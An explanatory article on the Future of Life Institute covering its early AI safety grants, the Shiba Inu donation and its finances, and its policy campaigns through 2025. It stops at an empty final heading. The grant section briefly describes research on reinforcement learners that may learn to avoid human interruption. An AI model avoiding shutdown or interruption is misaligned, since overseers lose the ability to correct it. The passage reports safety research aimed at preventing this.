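# The Future of Life Institute's Crypto Fortune and Its Turn to AI Policy Advocacy

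## 2014 to 2020: a small institute that paid for AI safety research

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all from advanced artificial intelligence. Five people founded it in March 2014: Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT and its president in these years; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, who has been a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. Until 2020 FLI was small, its officers took no pay, and it spent most of its money on grants to scholars who studied how to make AI safe. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens that it valued in its accounts at about $665 million, and FLI has since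 become one of the most visible campaigners for AI regulation. People now openly disagree about whether campaigning does more for safety than research, which makes FLI's early years as a research funder relevant.

The founders worried about relying on trial and error to manage powerful technologies. In the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), Tegmark argued that people could learn to handle fire by making mistakes, but would do better to plan ahead with nuclear weapons, synthetic biology or a future strong AI. Nobody knew how long they had to plan. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, quoted Aguirre's guess that machines as flexible as people might be fifty years away, or much less.

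AI safety research looks for methods that make an AI system do what people want, even in situations its designers did not foresee. Hardly anyone did this for a living in 2014. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts the field's spending that year at $1.75 million, almost all of it at two places (the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California). In 2015 the field spent about $3.3 million. These figures leave out mainstream computer science that might turn out to help with safety. The US National Science Foundation spent $194.6 million on information and intelligent systems in 2015, according to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*, roughly sixty times what the safety field spent.

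### Musk's ten million dollars

In January 2015 FLI brought 79 people to Puerto Rico for three days of talks on the future of AI. Tallinn alone paid for the conference. Its participants produced an open letter in favour of research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and an accompanying document of research priorities. On 15 January Elon Musk pledged $10 million. CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk that Musk advised, said most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to economics, law, ethics and policy.

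By FLI's account, Musk was persuaded by the list of signatories, which included research heads at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quoted him as agreeing with "all these leading AI researchers". So the research program began with an open letter, which is a tool of advocacy, meaning all work intended to change policy or public opinion.

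FLI then called for proposals. Nearly 300 teams applied, requesting a total of $105 million. Musk had capped funding for this round at $6 million and required FLI to spend $2 million a year for three years, so any one- or two-year project would have left money unspent in the later years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the grantmaker, now called Coefficient Giving, read the applications, decided that good ones would be rejected for lack of money, and added $1,186,000. Its staff also persuaded some applicants to extend their projects over more years so that Musk's money could fund them.

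Dario Amodei, who was then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and is now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sat on the review panel. He argued for eleven proposals that might otherwise have been rejected in the first round. Ten of them advanced, and four won grants.

One weakness of the competition was that it funded little work on deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. FLI advised the finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and it limited overhead costs to 15%. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets was one reason, and that it also helped explain why so little deep learning work was among the winners.

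On 1 July 2015 FLI named 37 winning teams and said their grants totaled about $7 million ($7.1 million in its annual report). The 37 published amounts add up to $6.7 million, and FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now lists a total of $6.5 million, presumably because some grants came out smaller than planned. The largest grant by far, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The median grant was $125,000, often for three years of work.

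### What the grantees did

Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to study how a machine could learn what people value by watching what they do. The usual algorithms for this assume that people choose well, so they would infer from someone's procrastination that the person did not much want to finish the task. Evans and two colleagues, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, inferred preferences using a model in which the person may be ignorant of some facts or inconsistent over time. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists their paper and a follow-up on further biases.

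Bostrom's grant supported work on how to switch off an AI system. A reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards, may treat human interruptions as part of its surroundings and learn to avoid them. In a 2016 paper, Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind described a way to make such a learner disregard interruptions in its training data. FLI credited the paper with helping to bring worries about control into the mainstream. FLI had an interest in thinking so because it had funded the work, but having a DeepMind researcher as co-author did give the paper some credibility at the time.

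MIRI used its $250,000 for more abstract work. Its researchers developed an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. They intended it as a step towards programs that can reason about their own successors. In the year the paper appeared, FLI predicted that the idea could "revolutionize" fields such as economics.

AI Impacts, a project that studies when human-level AI might arrive, received one of the institute's smaller grants, $49,310. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, estimated that this money and an even smaller grant from Oxford would pay one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

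### What the program bought

By the spring of 2017 the grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or attended 87 workshops. FLI counted another 33 papers for 2017. It is hard to tell from these figures how much safety research the grants added, because most grantees were working academics who would have published something anyway, possibly on safety.

The most useful retrospective is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). It is hardly neutral, since Open Philanthropy had put in money, FLI staff read the text before publication, and several of the judgments come from Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition before Open Philanthropy hired him. The verdict is still lukewarm. Of the 37 projects, Dewey thought four were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy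 might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened otherwise.

Open Philanthropy was less enthusiastic about the other grants. It would probably not have funded the six policy and strategy projects, and it thought it somewhat likely that at least some of them would have gone ahead anyway. Eight grants went to people or groups in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and already took AI risk seriously. Open Philanthropy thought these recipients were also somewhat likely to have done similar work without FLI. It had low confidence in many of these judgments because nobody there had studied the projects in depth.

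It had also grown more worried that researchers would relabel existing work as AI safety to win grants, then carry on as before. Small grants would do little to prevent this. Many of the projects received an average of about $60,000 a year for three years, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost.

Measuring the grants' effect would require a comparison group, and FLI had one in the roughly 260 applicants it turned down. An evaluator could have compared the share of teams that took up safety research among those that narrowly missed a grant and those that narrowly won one. The difference would be a fair estimate of what a grant did. Open Philanthropy did not attempt this and relied on grantees' reports and its staff's impressions.

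Totals for the whole field cannot replace that test. AI Impacts put AI safety spending at $6.6 million in 2016, twice the 2015 figure. By its own figures, FLI spent about $2.2 million on research in 2016, a third of that total, and its grants funded most of the academic technical work. But Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014, and Google DeepMind was building its own safety team. The field would have grown without FLI, though probably more slowly and with fewer professors.

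There is a stronger case that the grants made AI safety research more respectable. The grantees included the sitting president and a past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, as well as the president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. People of that standing would not join a cause they found silly for $200,000. There was also a small effect on public funding. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and grantee, persuaded the National Science Foundation to include language like FLI's in one of its calls for proposals. As Open Philanthropy understood it, the agency's program director had approached Russell partly because of the open letter. If so, at least some of the credit belongs to the letter rather than the grants.

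FLI ran a second, more competitive round in 2018, again with Musk's money. This one focused on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most mental tasks. According to FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams asked for $47 million, and ten of them shared $2 million. One of the two largest grants, $276,000, went to Allan Dafoe's program on the governance of AI. Dafoe's group, known as GovAI, published a research agenda for that field the same year and thanked FLI among its funders. But FLI's grants were due to start only that September, so they can't have paid for much of the agenda.

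### Campaigns on the side

FLI campaigned from its first full year. In 2015 it worked with Russell and Toby Walsh, another AI researcher, on an open letter against offensive autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. More than 20,000 people signed it.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gathered 146 researchers, executives and scholars at Asilomar in California, where they settled on 23 principles for the development of AI. More than 1,200 AI researchers had signed them by early 2018. Tegmark wrote in FLI's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) that the 2015 letter had been vague, while the principles had "real teeth" because they explicitly mentioned superintelligence and existential risk. Getting leading researchers to sign such language in 2017 was bold, but the principles were not binding. California endorsed them in August 2018 through a resolution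 that FLI had worked on with a state assemblyman and that both houses passed unanimously. FLI called the resolution a law, but it only expressed support and was not binding either.

FLI reached far more people with *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute film it made with Russell in 2017 about a near future in which autonomous weapons are cheap and almost impossible to stop. Russell showed it at a United Nations meeting on conventional weapons, and FLI estimated that it had 70 million views by the end of 2018. In 2018 FLI also collected a pledge from more than 240 companies and organisations not to develop such weapons, and it helped Walsh with a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that planned an AI weapons laboratory with an arms company. KAIST backed down within a week, which was the clearest win of the period. FLI did not achieve its larger aim of international limits on these weapons,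 and Tegmark reported in its review of 2018 that the United Nations effort to set them had collapsed.

Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000 for general support in 2016 and praised the Puerto Rico conference, but it was sceptical of nearly everything in FLI's plans that looked like public persuasion. It did not expect FLI's news pages to improve press coverage much, and it saw only a weak link between a campaign to divest from nuclear weapons makers and changes in nuclear policy.

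### The accounts before 2021

FLI did all of this with little money. The dollar figures below come from the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, and the research shares come from FLI's annual reports.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end | Share spent on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2.11M | $1.70M | $0.58M | 89% |
| 2016 | $3.29M | $2.71M | $1.16M | 84% |
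| 2017 | $2.31M | $1.95M | $1.51M | 61% |
| 2018 | $2.72M | $2.99M | $1.24M | 75% |
| 2019 | $2.38M | $1.28M | $2.35M | – |
| 2020 | $0.48M | $0.47M | $2.36M | – |

FLI's revenue from 2015 to 2018 totaled $10.4 million, which probably understates the money it directed, at least at the start. FLI reported 2015 spending of $2.9 million in its annual report, well above the figure in the filing. A community foundation in Silicon Valley also managed a separate fund for the grants, so some of the money may never have passed through FLI's accounts.

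Outreach accounted for 3% of FLI's spending in 2015, 7% in 2016 and 26% in 2017, the year of *Slaughterbots*. The 2017 share was only about half a million dollars, mostly for the website and videos, and excludes the Asilomar conference, which FLI counted separately. The later turn to advocacy was therefore a change of proportion, since FLI had already used methods from open letters to viral films on a small budget. At the end of 2020 it owned $2.4 million. Buterin's gift a few months later was worth about 280 times that on the day FLI booked it.

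## 2021 to 2025: Buterin's gift and where the money went

Shiba Inu (SHIB) is a cryptocurrency that anonymous developers started as a joke in 2020. They sent half of all the tokens to Buterin without asking him. Anyone can do this, because Ethereum addresses are public and recipients don't have to approve transfers. The gift was good advertising for the coin, and it seemed to take half the supply off the market, since few people expected Buterin to move the tokens.

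The price then soared, and in May 2021, when his share was nominally worth billions of dollars, Buterin decided to get rid of it. He destroyed most of the tokens and split the rest about equally between an Indian Covid relief fund and FLI. The price fell sharply once people noticed the Indian gift. Traders had treated Buterin's tokens as if they would never be sold, and now charities held many of them and would want to sell them for dollars. The whole crypto market crashed a week later.

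### What the tokens were worth

InfluenceWatch, a US website that tracks the funding of advocacy groups, puts the gift to FLI at $665.8 million. This is the gift's book value, the amount an organisation records when it receives an asset. For tokens, that is the number received multiplied by the quoted price that day.

A token's quoted price is the price of its most recent trade, which may have been tiny. Suppose buyers have offered to take 1,000 tokens at $1.00, another 1,000 at $0.90, and so on down to $0.10. Someone with 10,000 tokens appears to have $10,000 at the quoted price of $1.00, but if she sells them all at once, she receives $5,500 and no buyers are left. Selling slowly helps because new buyers may turn up, but others may see the sale coming and sell first. With a holding this large in a joke coin, the sale could easily have raised far less than the quoted value.

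Buterin later wrote that he had expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million for the tokens, but that it cashed out about $500 million.

FLI's tax filing for 2021 roughly supports the higher figure. ProPublica lists contributions of $670.5 million that year, so other donors gave at most $4.7 million. It also lists a $123.6 million loss on asset sales. If FLI had sold all its SHIB by December and the whole loss came from those sales, the tokens brought in about $542 million, or 81 cents for each dollar of book value. FLI earned another $2.6 million on investments and spent $16.1 million. With the $2.4 million it had at the start of the year and about $1.2 million in other gains, it ended 2021 with net assets of $537.1 million.

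### The year the money left

By the end of 2022, FLI had $11.6 million left. According to its *Statements of Financial Position*, it had given $372.7 million in grants, lost $150.8 million on its investments, and spent $6.3 million on its own programs and management. It took in little besides $4.4 million in dividends and interest.

The investment loss was 28% of what FLI owned at the start of the year. Comparing the accounts with the tax filing shows that about $90 million of the loss came from sales and the other $61 million from declines in investments FLI had not sold. Nearly every kind of investment did badly in 2022, but US shares lost only about 18%, so FLI probably held something riskier for at least part of the year, perhaps crypto. By December its digital assets were worth $28,400.

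The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) shows little of this. It reports spending of $4.4 million on FLI's own activities and presents five selected grants worth $3.7 million, about 1% of what FLI gave away that year. The largest of the five went to Wise Ancestors, a biodiversity project that sequences genomes.

### Where the grants went

The biggest recipient was the Lightcone Foundation, which FLI set up in Nevada in 2022 to make grants. It is unrelated to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. Kindora, a website that compiles grant data from tax filings, lists $162,587,667 from FLI to establish the foundation. The foundation's 2022 tax return, on a similar site called Siviq, shows the same figure. About $112.6 million arrived as publicly traded securities and the other $50 million presumably as cash. The foundation had no employees. Tegmark was its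 president, and the other directors were Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn. All four also sat on FLI's board.

FLI gave another $25 million to found the Future of Life Foundation, a charity that develops and supports new institutions. The foundation spent none of it in 2022, and Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, records only $10,877 in interest. At 2022 interest rates, $25 million would earn that much in a few days, so the money probably arrived just before the year ended.

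That leaves about $185 million. Kindora's incomplete list accounts for a few million dollars more, including the Wise Ancestors grant, but includes no recipient for the remaining $180 million or so. Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation cannot have received that money, because their returns show no other contributions that year.

A donor-advised fund is a plausible destination for the $180 million. This is an account at a larger charity, the sponsor, which legally owns the money while the donor recommends where it should go. FLI gave $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2021, apparently for such an account, and Lightcone opened one there with another $10 million in 2022. FLI's annual report also lists an "amount recommended" for each of its selected grants, a phrase donors to these funds usually use. But $180 million is much more than either known deposit, and the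 report's wording is weak evidence of where the money went.

### Why move it at all

US law treats a charity that depends on one donor as a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public charity in some other way. Private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year and pay tax on their investment income, and they face penalties that make lobbying nearly impossible. FLI wanted to lobby, but after a gift of $665.8 million it would have struggled to show that it had broad public support.

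One solution is to become a supporting organisation, a charity that counts as public because of its ties to another public charity. FLI now has this status. Its 2024 return, also on Siviq, names the Future of Life Foundation as the charity it supports, and Lightcone's return names the same foundation. The law recognises this arrangement, though it looks odd because FLI itself created and funded the foundation.

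There are other reasons to split the money up. Savings in a separate foundation are safer if someone sues the organisation that runs the campaigns. A donor-advised fund has no annual payout requirement of its own, and its sponsor can handle the paperwork for grants to foreign universities or to projects without charitable status. The fund also gives the donor some privacy, since the sponsor's name appears on the grants. But splitting the money up also means that outsiders can no longer see from FLI's accounts how much money is available to support it.

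### How it comes back

Lightcone gave FLI $4.25 million in 2023 and $21.05 million in 2024. In both years the gifts were investments, which FLI sold to pay its bills. In 2025 Lightcone gave $45.2 million, which was 99% of FLI's revenue according to the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025. All other donors together gave $36,821 that year.

FLI itself owned $5.7 million at the end of 2025, enough for about six weeks at that year's rate of spending. It therefore does not have an endowment of $665.8 million. Sales of the tokens brought in less than that, market losses in 2022 removed another $150.8 million, and most of the remaining money belongs to other legal entities. The *Finances* page on FLI's website describes the gift more carefully, as one "part of which serves as an endowment".

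Lightcone's filings allow a rough estimate of that part. Lightcone had $147.7 million at the end of 2022, mostly in listed securities. Kindora's most recent figure is $174.4 million, apparently for the end of 2024, by which time market gains had more than offset Lightcone's grants. Subtracting the $45.2 million that went to FLI in 2025 leaves about $129 million, before that year's investment returns and other grants. The amount is probably between $120 million and $150 million.

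An endowment meant to last usually pays out 4% or 5% a year. Lightcone's 2025 grant to FLI alone was 26% of its assets. At that pace, and without large investment gains, Lightcone would run out of money in about three years, unless FLI's leaders can also draw on the roughly $180 million whose recipient Kindora does not name.

### What FLI spends it on

The table combines the 2025 statements with the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for the previous two years. Figures are in millions of dollars.

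| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to charitable organisations | 9.20 | 7.26 | 26.72 |
| Marketing and communications | 0.96 | 1.86 | 5.79 |
| Payroll | 2.59 | 3.56 | 5.02 |
| Legal and professional fees | 1.90 | 2.03 | 4.37 |
| Contracts and awards | 0.66 | 1.19 | 2.00 |
| Travel and events | 0.49 | 0.85 | 1.72 |
| Other | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| **Total** | **16.32** | **17.40** | **46.19** |

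The figure for FLI's grants in 2023 is misleading because it includes $6.5 million to Lightcone, which sent money to FLI the same year. Kindora lists this as a second grant from FLI to Lightcone, and it must date from 2023 because it appears in neither Lightcone's 2022 return nor FLI's 2024 return. Without it, FLI's 2023 grants come to about $2.7 million, and the growth since then is much steeper than it appears in the table.

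FLI's spending on marketing grew sixfold in two years, to $5.8 million, but was still only an eighth of its total spending in 2025, when grants made up 58%. Grants can also pay for other groups' advocacy, so their large share doesn't show that FLI is still mainly a funder of research, as it was in 2015.

FLI's return for 2024 lists most of the recipients. The largest sum, $2.5 million, went through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation to a mix of groups and projects, including Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation; Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI; The Elders, a group of former world leaders; and university research on nuclear war. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI received $1.5 million for general support. The Federation of American Scientists received $750,000 to study how AI affects global risks, and another $620,000 went to research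 on the consequences of nuclear war.

Only one of the named grants clearly paid for technical AI safety research, $365,000 for work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. That is about 5% of the year's grant money. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the return lists about $1 million in foreign grants only by region.

FLI also paid for research through contracts. Its best-paid contractor in 2024, Mithril Security, received $1.45 million, four times the Berkeley grant, for research and development on securing computing hardware. The next two were Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, which received $1.1 million, and the law firm Dentons, which received $439,000 for strategy and lobbying.

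FLI spent $401,201 in 2024 on lobbying in the legal sense, meaning attempts to influence particular laws. That was up from $89,004 in 2021 but well under the $1 million that tax law allowed. The figure is a poor measure of how much FLI campaigns, since open letters and advertising mostly fall outside the legal definition. On the same tax return, FLI reported spending $3.9 million on outreach and $3.0 million on policy work.

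The 2025 accounts don't name the recipients of the $26.7 million in grants. The note on related parties lists no grants to FLI's sister organisations, and US accounting rules would require it to include large ones, so most of the money probably went to outsiders. How much of it paid for research is unknown. If the mix was similar to 2024's, technical safety work received a small share.

The Improve the News Foundation, a news project that Tegmark founded, received $8.3 million from FLI between 2021 and 2023 and $8.0 million from Lightcone in 2023 and 2024, according to Kindora's lists. The $16.3 million total is nearly twice what FLI's first two rounds of AI safety grants paid out. The project is very different from the research that built FLI's reputation, though better news may well help people think about AI.

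### The grant program and the fellowships

FLI did put some of the gift into research grants, as it had before. In the summer of 2021 it announced a multiyear, $25 million grant program for work on reducing existential risk. That was less than a twentieth of what the tokens had probably brought in, and about as much as FLI gave the Future of Life Foundation the following year.

The program's best-known part is the Vitalik Buterin fellowships in AI existential safety. In 2022 FLI chose one postdoctoral fellow, Nisan Stiennon, and its first eight PhD fellows, including Stephen Casper, Erik Jenner and Usman Anwar. FLI pays PhD fellows' tuition and gives them a stipend and a research fund for the length of the degree. It also arranges for them to meet other safety researchers.

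The fellowships avoid the relabelled work and undersized grants that Open Philanthropy worried about in the 2015 program. Each one fully funds a student at a stage when people are still choosing a field, though some of the fellows would surely have worked on AI safety anyway.

The program also paid for research on other dangers. In 2022 FLI called for proposals on the humanitarian effects of nuclear war, including urban fires, smoke and the collapse of food supplies. The nuclear grants in the 2024 return resulted from that call.

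### Who controls the money

FLI's five directors are its five founders. Tegmark is president, and Aguirre has run the organisation day to day as executive director since at least 2022. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark are married, and FLI disclosed a family relationship on the board in its 2024 return. Only two of the five directors are independent by the return's definition.

In 2024 FLI paid Aguirre $474,839 plus benefits, and a related organisation paid Tegmark $457,840. Independent directors set the salaries by comparing them with pay at nonprofits of similar size, according to the return. In 2025 FLI also paid one director $333,185 in consulting fees. These are large sums for a charity that volunteers ran five years earlier, though AI companies pay senior people far more.

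Aguirre also sits on the boards of seven related nonprofits, including Lightcone, the Future of Life Foundation and Wise Ancestors. The people who decide how much Lightcone gives FLI therefore overlap heavily with the people who spend the money at FLI. Lightcone's directors could refuse to renew a grant if they thought a campaign had failed, as an outside funder could, but they would be overruling their own decisions at FLI.

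Buterin's gift was unconditional, and FLI says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. This protects FLI from a donor who changes his mind, so when Buterin came to dislike how FLI used his money, all he could do was object publicly.

Tallinn, who has given money to FLI in the past, is the only donor with a vote. He is one of its five directors and is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. FLI accepts no donations from governments, Big Tech or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, naming Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI specifically. The rule covers companies, however, and Tallinn was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic. His investments are a more direct tie to the industry than the rule might suggest, though there is little sign that they have softened FLI's position on either company.

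The board's judgement failed at least once. In 2022 FLI offered $100,000 to a foundation tied to *Nya Dagbladet*, a Swedish far-right newspaper, without first vetting it adequately. Tegmark signed the letter of intent. FLI withdrew the offer after looking into the foundation more closely, and paid nothing.

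## 2023 to 2026: the pause letter, the EU AI Act and mass campaigns

FLI's best-known campaign cost it little, as it spent less than $1 million on marketing in all of 2023. In March of that year, it published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released GPT-4, a language model, a week earlier. FLI wanted a pause that covered every key developer and that outsiders could verify, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to one quickly. During the pause, the companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to check.

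More than 33,000 people signed the pause letter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report*. They included deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and historian Yuval Noah Harari. Pranksters added some false names at first, so FLI had to start checking signatures before publishing them.

The sharpest criticism came from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose 2021 paper FLI had cited in the letter. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned that large language models string together likely words without understanding them. The four researchers objected that FLI's talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention to speculative dangers and away from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, flooding the internet with synthetic text and gathering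 power in a few hands. They wanted rules that forced companies to be open about their data and models.

Tegmark replied that citing a paper for one claim did not mean its authors endorsed the letter, and that people should take both present and future risks seriously. He was right about the citation. His critics had a point about priorities, because a pause on models stronger than GPT-4 would do nothing about GPT-4. But FLI had also asked for labels on synthetic media and legal liability for harm caused by AI, which would have helped with the problems the four researchers cared about.

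Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, thought a six-month pause was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt.

### What the letter changed

No laboratory paused. Musk had set up his own AI company, xAI, in the same month he signed the letter. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) on a warning from Anthropic conceded that the institute's call "was not heeded".

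The letter had more influence on the debate. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament, including the two who led its work on the EU's AI law, answered with an open letter. They rejected FLI's more alarming passages but accepted its main message, promised rules for very powerful AI, and asked the American president and the head of the European Commission to call a summit. Their reply is the best evidence that FLI's letter influenced politicians, because they named it as their reason for writing.

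A month later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, though they had not signed FLI's letter (Fortune, 2023). The pause letter may have made it easier for them to speak up, but the statement they signed came from another group and did not ask them to stop anything.

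Americans also grew more worried about AI. The Pew Research Center found that 52% were more concerned than excited about it in the summer of 2023, up from 38% in December 2022. But ChatGPT had reached most of them between the two surveys, and it would have unsettled people even without the letter.

In November 2023 Britain hosted 28 governments at Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety, where they jointly warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Tegmark attended, and FLI had supplied a draft declaration and proposed that the summit reconvene every six months. The next summit was held six months later in Seoul, where 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments that FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel, called insufficient. FLI deserves some credit for helping bring the first summit about, though the British government had its own reasons to want it and had talked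 directly to the heads of the AI laboratories.

### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

FLI has a stronger claim to have influenced the EU AI Act, which it began working on well before the pause letter. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended use. Software for screening job applicants counted as high-risk and had to meet strict requirements, while a spam filter faced almost none. A general-purpose AI model, which can do many tasks, has no single intended use, so its developer could sell it without meeting the high-risk requirements. A small company that built a recruitment tool on it would have to meet them all.

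FLI pointed out this gap in its comments to the Commission in August 2021. It argued that duties should fall on the developer, who has the data, money and access needed to test a model and fix its faults. A company that rents the model often can't do either.

In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states, proposed to exempt general-purpose AI systems unless they were put to a high-risk use. France reversed this in the spring of 2022 with a text that put duties on the systems' developers. The Council adopted a version of the French proposal on 6 December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT. The member states had negotiated the text before the release brought general-purpose AI to wide public attention.

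ChatGPT then made the EU AI Act more consequential. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for specific duties on the developers of foundation models, its term for large models that others build on. That November France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules with codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. The French and German governments feared that regulation would hold back their countries' promising AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. FLI opposed the proposal. The negotiators agreed on binding rules in December, after more than 36 hours of talks over three days.

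Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must document how they built and tested them, give companies that build on them the information they need, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4.

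FLI had suggested using computing power to measure a model's strength when it explained the pause letter. The choice of the same metric proves little, because many researchers favoured it and it is one of the few things a regulator can measure before a model is finished.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. Most of the leading companies signed a voluntary code that spells out how to follow the rules, but Meta refused. The Act does not require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose model, so in that respect it is much weaker than the drug-style testing FLI now asks for.

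FLI wrote in its *2024 Annual Report* that it "helped shape" the law, which is fair. It raised the problem when few others in Brussels were talking about it, and the Council moved towards its position before ChatGPT came out. But consumer groups, the Mozilla Foundation and The Future Society, a think tank, also wanted rules for general-purpose models, and in 2023 Gebru and other critics of the pause letter jointly argued against exempting them. By then members of Parliament needed little persuading. FLI probably helped more to get general-purpose AI into the negotiations than to keep it there.

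FLI still has an office in Brussels, and the Future of Life Institute files its audited accounts with the German parliament's lobby register.

### Lobbying in the United States

American tax law limits how much a charity can lobby. Many charities choose a formula that sets their annual lobbying allowance at 20% of the first $500,000 they spend, plus a smaller share of spending above that. The allowance reaches its maximum of $1 million when a charity spends $17 million a year. According to ProPublica's figures, FLI's total spending only just reached that level in 2024. Its spending more than doubled in 2025, when $1 million was about 2% of the total. Only a quarter of the allowance can be spent on urging the public to press legislators about a particular bill.

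Congress.wiki, a site that compiles lobbying disclosures, lists about $450,000 in filings for FLI through March 2026, all from the outside firm Dentons. FLI reported almost as much on its tax return for 2024 alone. The difference is probably because the tax definition of lobbying includes state lobbying and work by FLI's own staff, which Dentons's federal filings don't cover.

FLI has had little success in Washington. In October 2023 the Senate invited FLI's Tegmark to one of its closed forums on AI. He called for a federal AI agency and for developers to be liable when their most advanced systems cause harm. Congress has enacted neither proposal.

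FLI's main American effort in 2024 was supporting a California bill, SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down, and it would have exposed them to lawsuits over some disasters. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. FLI was one of many supporters, and three other groups sponsored the bill. One sponsor, Encode, has received money from FLI, so FLI's own lobbying figures may understate its contribution.

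FLI predicted that similar bills would soon succeed, and it was largely right. California passed a milder law in 2025, based mainly on transparency, and New York passed its own. In 2026 FLI told its newsletter readers that Illinois had passed "America's strongest AI safety bill". SB 1047 prepared legislators for all of these bills, but a whole coalition deserves the credit.

A charity that wants to lobby more can set up an affiliate under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which allows unlimited lobbying but gives donors no tax deduction. Longterm Wiki, a site on AI safety organisations, lists one for FLI called Future of Life Action and Research, but the site's automated fact check could not confirm the entry, so it is weak evidence that the affiliate exists. If the affiliate does exist, its lobbying would not appear in FLI's figures.

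### From a pause to a prohibition

In October 2025 FLI asked for much more than a six-month pause. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support.

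The signatories were also more varied than before. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, signed alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama; Prince Harry; and the rapper will.i.am. FLI was trying to show politicians that voters of every kind agreed, whereas in 2015 and 2023 it had relied mainly on the authority of scientists.

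To support this, FLI published a poll in which some 64% of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until it was provably safe and controllable, while 5% favoured developing it as fast as possible. Futurism put the finding near the top of its coverage. The wording accounts for some of the 64%, since few people will argue for unsafe machines. FLI also did not say who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, how inspectors would tell a forbidden project from a permitted one, or how to bind China, which are the hardest parts of a ban. Hundreds of prominent people could sign partly because the statement was so short.

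No government has adopted the ban. FLI's clearest achievement here was finding allies outside the AI field, and it soon tried to organize them into a movement.

### New Orleans and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

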